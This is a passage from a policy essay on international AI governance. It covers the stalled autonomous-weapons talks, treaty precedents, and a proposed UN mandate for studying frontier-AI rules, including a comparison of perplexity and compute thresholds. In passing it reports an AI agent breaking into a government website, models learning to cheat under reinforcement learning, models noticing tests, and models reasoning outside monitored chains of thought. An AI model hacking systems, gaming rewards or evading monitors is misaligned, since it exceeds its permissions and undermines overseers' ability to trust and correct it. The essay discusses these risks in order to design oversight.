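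Russia had already set similar conditions in 2024, when it wanted each non-governmental group to speak once, informally, after the states had finished, according to a meeting report from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 was shortened and lasted 31 minutes. The 2026 conference failed to review how states were carrying out the existing convention, which Nakamitsu regretted because civilian casualties are rising.

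Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Parties to other treaties still seek consensus without requiring it. In 1995, for example, the ozone treaty's members overrode Russia's objection because their practice did not let one objector block a consensus. The CCW's parties have no such practice, and adopting one would presumably require consensus.

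The veto gives Russia and the United States little legal protection, because a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and both could stay out. Presumably they object to the indirect effects. A treaty gives campaigners and allied governments a standard by which to criticize states that stay out, puts pressure on companies and banks, and over time can support the argument that its rules bind everyone.

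### Leaving the forum

The landmine treaty grew out of the same forum, the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in little more than a year to sign one. Only states committed to a ban took full part in the drafting. The rules of the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

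Another group of states followed the same route to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Governments negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can call a conference and no state has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) recommended that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons take one of these routes.

Campaigners and some officials are now repeating that advice. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in March 2026 of the risk that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if there was no agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. The November decision does not prevent such a treaty, and the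 two processes could run side by side.

The record of the landmine treaty supports both sides. More than 160 states joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States never joined, yet over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. But the ban held best where states did not expect to need mines. Russia, China and India stayed out, and Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

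That is a worrying precedent for autonomous weapons, because the states most likely to fight a major war are also the ones investing most in them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, adds that such weapons are easy to buy or build, even for criminals. A treaty without the military powers would not disarm them, but it might still set a standard that arms exporters and allied armies would find awkward to ignore. It would also contain definitions and prohibitions, which a consensus text may lack.

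The nuclear weapons ban is the less encouraging case, since no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. A breakaway treaty's effect seems to depend on whether outsiders care about its members' opinion or trade, and the same would be true of an AI treaty without the United States or China.

Threatening to leave the forum might also improve the offer inside it, but the evidence is thin. Campaigners had been openly recommending another route since at least 2021, and in 2026 Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". The United States may have moved from five years to two partly because of the threat, or only because negotiators were tired at four in the morning.

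Supporters of a weapons treaty would probably gain most by setting a date. If they start preparing a separate text in 2027, they can compare it with the experts' draft in 2028 and go ahead with their own if that draft is weak. If they wait for the experts to finish, any landmine-style process would begin in 2029 at the earliest.

| | Mercury (2009) | Plastics (2022) | Autonomous weapons (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
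| Verb | "Prepare" | "Develop" | "Elaborate", after Russia refused "negotiate" |
| Subject | Listed in detail, from supply and trade to emissions and compliance | "Full life cycle" of plastic, with production in dispute | Lethal autonomous weapons, with no agreed prohibitions |
| Legal form | Binding, with room for voluntary parts | Binding, with room for voluntary parts | Open, with a recommendation to follow |
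| Decision rule | Not in the mandate, and no dispute stopped the talks | Not in the mandate, and still in dispute | Consensus, written into the mandate |
| Deadline | Before the Council's meeting in early 2013, met | "Ambition" of finishing by the end of 2024, missed | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

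## What a mandate to explore a global AI agreement would have to settle

Governments have not yet given any body a mandate to negotiate, or even study, binding rules for frontier AI. The closest they have come is a one-page appeal that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at the UN on 21 September 2026. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories. They represent 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Reports of 22 countries are based on the number of signatures.

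The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

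Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. But the IAEA inspects under treaties, and the leaders don't mention a treaty. They also don't name any thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed the appeal. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres endorsed it, but his term ends on 31 December 2026.

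### The Security Council and the red lines

Two days later France chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That day Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the appeal, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

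Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned the Council against a drift towards "global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. CNews reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global system as soon as possible. Britain's foreign secretary also spoke, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published the speech as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The French and Russian positions below come from Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

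| Government | What its representative wanted |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Countries share good practice and build their own capacity. No global regulation |
| China | A global system based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency measures |
| Russia | Each state decides its own controls. Talks are between governments and by consensus |
| France | States write common rules within the UN |
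| Britain | One set of global principles and standards, with AI at the heart of its G20 presidency in 2027 |

Kratsios also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He was arguing against global rules, but this is also a fair argument for an exploratory mandate, because a body that only worked out how to measure AI would be trying to understand it. The Trump administration would probably still object if the body's report could lead to negotiations.

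China did not sign, though its position looks closer to the Finnish and Norwegian one. One reason may be Fu's dislike of exclusive "small circles" in technology, a phrase from etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). Eleven of the 20 signatory states are European, and most of the others have close ties to the West.

Campaigners had asked for much more a year earlier. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Semafor doubted that the United States and China would go along. The French Center for AI Safety helped organise the call,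 according to a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Governments had not started negotiating any red lines by early December 2026. The campaigners' statement did not name any, partly because the organisers could not agree on the wording. That was hard for a small team of people who wanted red lines, so 193 governments would probably need a study stage before negotiating.

### Who would run the talks

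The General Assembly includes every state and can create a working group by majority vote. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad, and France also wants rules made there. The Elders, a group of former leaders, call the UN's role essential. But Trump has told the Assembly that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

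The Security Council can bind all UN members. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* thinks the danger of AI starting a war falls "squarely within" the Council's mandate. But any permanent member could veto the group's creation.

The G7 already has the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers and was later opened to other countries. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* presses for joint action against AI-enabled fraud. However, China is not in the G7, and the United States holds the group's presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both countries and will have a British presidency that wants to work on AI. It decides by consensus and has no permanent staff, so it could start a study more easily than finish one. Five of the 20 signatory states are G20 members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa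 and Türkiye.

A smaller coalition could start right away, though Fu would probably call it a small circle. If the Netherlands signed, the coalition could withhold the machines that make advanced chips. A memo described by the Alva Myrdal Centre suggests that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models of their own. This plan would not regulate AI, but countries with a competitive model would be harder to ignore in a negotiation.

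China presented its own candidate, a World AI Cooperation Organization, to representatives of more than 70 states and international organisations at the UN on 31 July 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports. A UN mandate should therefore specify how the new group would work with China's organization, since the two could otherwise write competing standards.

The General Assembly seems the best choice for a study, mainly because states left out of a smaller group would have an easy reason to dismiss that group's findings. The coalition could still pay for the work and prepare the first papers.

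### What the group would do, and in what legal form

The Finnish and Norwegian appeal uses the verb "explore". The United States would prefer states to keep exchanging good practice, while the red-lines campaigners wanted an agreement. A mandate to explore is weak, because a group could explore for years and produce only a list of views. A mandate to assess the feasibility of a rule is somewhat stronger, because the group has to reach a judgment. A mandate to draft possible elements of an agreement is stronger still, and it doesn't commit anyone to sign.

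The leaders ask members to explore an institution, but an institution can exist for decades without binding anyone to much. States can also accept a rule and have an existing body check compliance. A mandate that covered only the institution would leave open which rules it should enforce, so the group should study the rules as well.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the Council narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests and a way to verify commitments. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans its members from developing such weapons by any means, so the AI ban would add little to their obligations and would be easier to agree on for that reason. Its value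 would depend on whether it required states to make companies test their models for the ability to help develop these weapons.

Leaving the legal form open kept opponents of a treaty in the mercury talks, and would probably be the only way to interest the United States now. The group could then compare voluntary standards, a declaration, a single treaty, and a framework convention with later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for cooperation on access to safe AI and fair distribution of its income, as well as on catastrophic risks. That breadth would attract poorer countries but give negotiators many more subjects to disagree about.

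The weapons talks show the risk of leaving the legal form open for too long. A reasonable compromise is to let the group study every form but require it to recommend one for each rule it proposes. For example, incident reporting might work as a treaty obligation while testing standards stayed voluntary.

### Which models to cover

Governments have promised to define thresholds before. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the EU said they would work out when a frontier model's risks become severe. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes their possible criteria, which included a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. The governments hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the statement adopted there set no thresholds.

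AI rules usually determine which models they cover by counting the operations used in training. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far less (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心). California's law on frontier AI applies only above 10²⁶ operations, though it also counts later training of the same model. A global rule that copied this threshold could miss some of the most capable models.

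In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, the measure of text prediction behind the company's published scores, as a shared yardstick instead. The model reads text that it has not seen in training, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. With *N* tokens and *pᵢ* the probability given to token *i*,

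log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and other measures, and not to cross it until they have reached a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it has kept falling as models have improved, whereas ordinary benchmarks eventually stop being useful.

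Pachocki admits that labs use different test texts, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, as thezvi points out, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that each model's log probabilities add up to −900. The model that divides the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, and the one that divides it into 900 larger tokens scores 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, that is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this example, but not the differences in test text.

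Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called perplexity an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
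| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. The measure behind that limit barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to thezvi, although the models became far more useful in that time.

Kaplan also expects that developers under such a limit would game the measure and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's own tests give this some support, since its larger models have lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at noticing tests, so their scores may understate their misalignment. He also concedes to Pachocki that more capable pretrained models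 can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Pachocki never proposed perplexity as the only measure. Kaplan would combine benchmarks taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence on how much AI is speeding up research, and resident outside auditors. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. His approach covers more of what makes a model dangerous, but would be harder for a government to write into a rule.

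A mandate would also have to settle whether any scale of capability is good enough. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no capability scale is an interval scale, on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. That is a problem for a series of evenly spaced limits. A single threshold only requires a measure that puts models in the right order, but different measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 differently.

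| Measure | When a developer knows the result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations used in training | Roughly, before the run | Misses gains in efficiency |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Combined benchmark score | After training | Developers can train for the tests |
| Tests for one dangerous skill | After training | Covers only the dangers that testers thought of |

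Only the measures in the first two rows would let governments stop a run early. The mandate should tell the group to apply several measures to the same models and report where the results differ, rather than choose one measure itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* casts doubt on whether rival labs and developers of open-weight models would accept a shared perplexity limit. These labs and developers would have less reason to refuse a trial of the measures.

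The mandate should also cover unreleased models. Anthropic's figures include three, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above the company's best public one. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal calls for testing before deployment, which might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### Military systems

The UN's existing AI bodies leave out military systems, and a new mandate could do the same. Fu told the Council that people must always make the final decision in military uses of AI, so China is willing to discuss the principle. American officials said something similar after the Shenzhen summit.

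Excluding military AI would make the mandate much easier to adopt, but it would also let a government train any model it liked by calling the project military. A narrower exclusion could cover weapons and military operations but not the training of general-purpose models. The study would then cover an army's training of a model above the threshold, but not its use of drones. The military powers would resist even this, because they would be reluctant to admit inspectors to their data centres. But a study would not require inspections, and it could at least estimate how much computing an exemption would hide.

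### Which enforcement options the group may study

The signatories of the appeal want verification, but the only response to a crossed threshold they have stated is a meeting. The mandate could stop there or let the group study stronger responses, including technical help, public findings of breach, loss of voting rights, certification rewarded with market access, and force.

Washington would probably object to putting market access on the list, because it already sets its own limits on chip exports. Beijing's reaction would be mixed. Fu defends every state's right to use technology peacefully and opposes "technological barriers", so China might welcome a study of trade limits if the study also examined when states should lift them. The NPT contains a similar bargain, in which members that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

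The mandate should let the group study market access as a means of enforcement. Otherwise, the group could recommend rules that states would gain from breaking, with little to deter them. The mandate should leave out the use of force, because the UN Charter already governs it and a clause on air strikes would drive away most of the states whose votes the mandate needs.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments have lost control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. That would reach most of the leading Western developers sooner than any treaty,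 but not a company whose own government wanted it to go ahead. An exploratory mandate wouldn't prevent such prosecutions.

### Companies and their secrets

Company leaders took up much of the Council's meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards to measure capabilities, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full record of what an AI agent did. He also warned that the biggest danger is an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

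It would be hard to do a study without AI developers, because they know how the models work, but they also compete with one another and would have to live under the resulting rules. Amodei has separately proposed five elements as a minimum for any AI law. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race as well. Russia wants talks between governments only. As a compromise, companies could testify, answer written questions and declare their interests, while governments did the drafting.

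The group would also need to see some information that companies keep secret. METR's work at Anthropic shows how far voluntary access can go. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark each place where a conclusion relied on non-public evidence. In a later study that went deeper, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this progress and some findings that had shaped METR's conclusions about risk.

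Readers therefore had to trust METR on an important point. Governments would be less trusting, especially if the evidence came from a rival's company. The group could choose a few experts from several countries to read confidential material under a duty of secrecy, and the group's report could say what a company withheld and who asked for the omission. The United States would probably not let a Chinese expert read Anthropic's files, nor would China be likely to let an American read a Chinese lab's files. If they refused, each country's testing institute could examine its own companies' models using an agreed method and exchange only the results.

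### Who can block a decision

China and Russia want decisions made by consensus, and the United States surely would too if it took part. Consensus makes sense for a treaty that needs the great powers, but it is a poor rule for a study, because experts can disagree and still write a useful report that sets out each view. The General Assembly can then vote on what to do next.

The UN General Assembly has started treaty talks by vote before. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to draft a convention on cybercrime. The United States and the EU's members voted against but joined the talks, probably because they expected a treaty to emerge with or without them. The drafting committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the finished text without a vote.

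A simple majority is the realistic threshold for starting a study. Neither the cybercrime proposal (57 percent) nor the Russian draft on AI of November 2026 (58 percent) would have passed if the Assembly had required two-thirds of the states voting yes or no. A higher threshold makes sense for adopting a treaty, because a treaty will matter little if a large minority rejects it.

### What poorer countries would get

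Both the appeal's signatories and China say that AI must not widen the gap between countries. The signatories offer expertise and trusted evaluation, while China offers training, partly through a group of friendly states at the UN. Over two years the group held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives, or about one per UN member, according to ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026).

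Neither offer includes much computing power or money, which experience with the ozone treaty suggests would change votes. The mandate could require the report to estimate, for every option, what poorer members would receive and who would pay. Delangue's remedy, wider use of open-source AI, is cheaper and would give countries models to run themselves, but it would also make misuse harder to stop.

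### Deadline, money and what follows

AI changes too quickly for a long study to be useful. The mercury group had 24 months. At the doubling rate the UN panel cites, AI could complete software tasks 11 to 64 times as long at the end of a 24-month study as at the start. A 12-month study with an interim report at six months would be better. If the group met by early 2027, the interim report could come out before the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact.

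The regular UN budget would be the fairest source of money, but a fragile one, since the United States is responsible for 22 percent of it. Voluntary contributions from governments would be quicker. The group should take no money from AI developers.

When a mandate expires, doing nothing is usually the easiest course. The mandate could automatically put the question of negotiations on the Assembly's agenda, an idea taken from the Iran deal's snapback clause, so that opponents would have to defeat it publicly rather than let it lapse.

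### A specimen mandate

The text below is an illustration. No government has proposed it. Square brackets mark alternatives.

> The [General Assembly | leaders of the G20 | states that signed the appeal of 21 September 2026]:
>
> 1. Creates a working group, open to all UN members, to [explore | assess the feasibility of | draft elements for] international rules on frontier AI and an institution to apply them.
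> 2. Asks the group to compare at least three options, including existing bodies and a binding treaty. For each, the group estimates the cost, explains how states would check compliance, and says whether the option would work without the United States or China.
> 3. Leaves the legal form open [and asks the group to recommend one for each rule].
> 4. Covers general-purpose models, released or not, above a limit on [training operations | tested abilities | any two agreed measures]. The group tries several measures on the same models and proposes how to revise the limit.
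> 5. Leaves out [all military AI | weapons and military operations, but not the training of general-purpose models].
> 6. Lets the group study reporting, inspection and technical help, [loss of voting rights, and limits on trade in chips and AI services], but not the use of force.
> 7. Invites companies and researchers to testify and declare their interests. Only states draft and vote. [States ask their leading developers to answer the group's questions.]
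> 8. Appoints [6 | 12] experts from at least [4 | 6] countries to read confidential evidence. The group marks each conclusion that relies on this evidence and reports who withheld what.
> 9. Asks the group to seek consensus. If the group cannot reach it, [two-thirds of those voting decide | the chair publishes the report with all dissents | the group issues no report].
> 10. Requires each option to include [training | computing time | a fund] for developing countries.
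> 11. Sets the first meeting within three months, an interim report six months later and a final report after [12 | 24] months. [The UN budget | A fund that accepts no money from AI developers] pays for the group.
> 12. Ends the group when it delivers its final report. The parent body votes within 60 days on whether to open negotiations.

### If the United States stays out

The Assembly could still adopt this text, and the group could still meet. But the group would have difficulty getting evidence, since most of the known computing power for AI is American. American companies might testify, as Altman and Amodei did at the Council, unless their government told them not to. The European Commission can evaluate American models sold in the EU, but it would have to protect the companies' secrets. The group's report would therefore rely mostly on public sources and voluntary disclosures.

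Options that need every major AI producer to take part would look bad in such a report. China would be unlikely to accept a cap on training if American companies had none. Incident reporting among members, shared tests and a common standard for selling AI in members' markets would still work. These measures could also affect American companies, which want to sell there.

The Paris statement of February 2025 shows the risk of settling for less. China signed it, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but the United States and Britain refused, and it put no obligations on anyone. A study is more likely to be useful later. The mercury group's options were ready when a new American president took office in 2009. The next change of president is due in January 2029, and a twelve-month study that began in 2027 would be finished by then, though its technical findings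 would need updating.

### If one state blocks consensus

If everyone joined and one state objected to everything, that state could not stop the General Assembly from creating the group, because a majority is enough. It could stop the G20 from doing so, and the mandate would probably fail.

The objector could next challenge the agenda or the list of speakers, as Russia did in the weapons talks. Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, the chair decides such points and a majority can overrule the chair, so one state could cause only a short delay. The mandate would have to say that those rules apply. Otherwise the group might spend its first session negotiating its own rules, as the plastics committee did in Paris.

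An objector's last opportunity to block the group's work comes with the final report. If the mandate requires consensus to issue anything, the objector can stop the report by withholding agreement until the deadline. If the chair may publish the report with the dissents, the objector gets a few pages to explain its position, and the Assembly votes 60 days later.

None of this makes the objecting state accept a rule. If only a small state objected, the others could go ahead without it and lose little. If China objected, negotiators would have a finished report and a majority for talks, but they would have to decide whether rules without China were worth having. The required estimate of whether each option would work without one of the two main producers is meant to help them decide.
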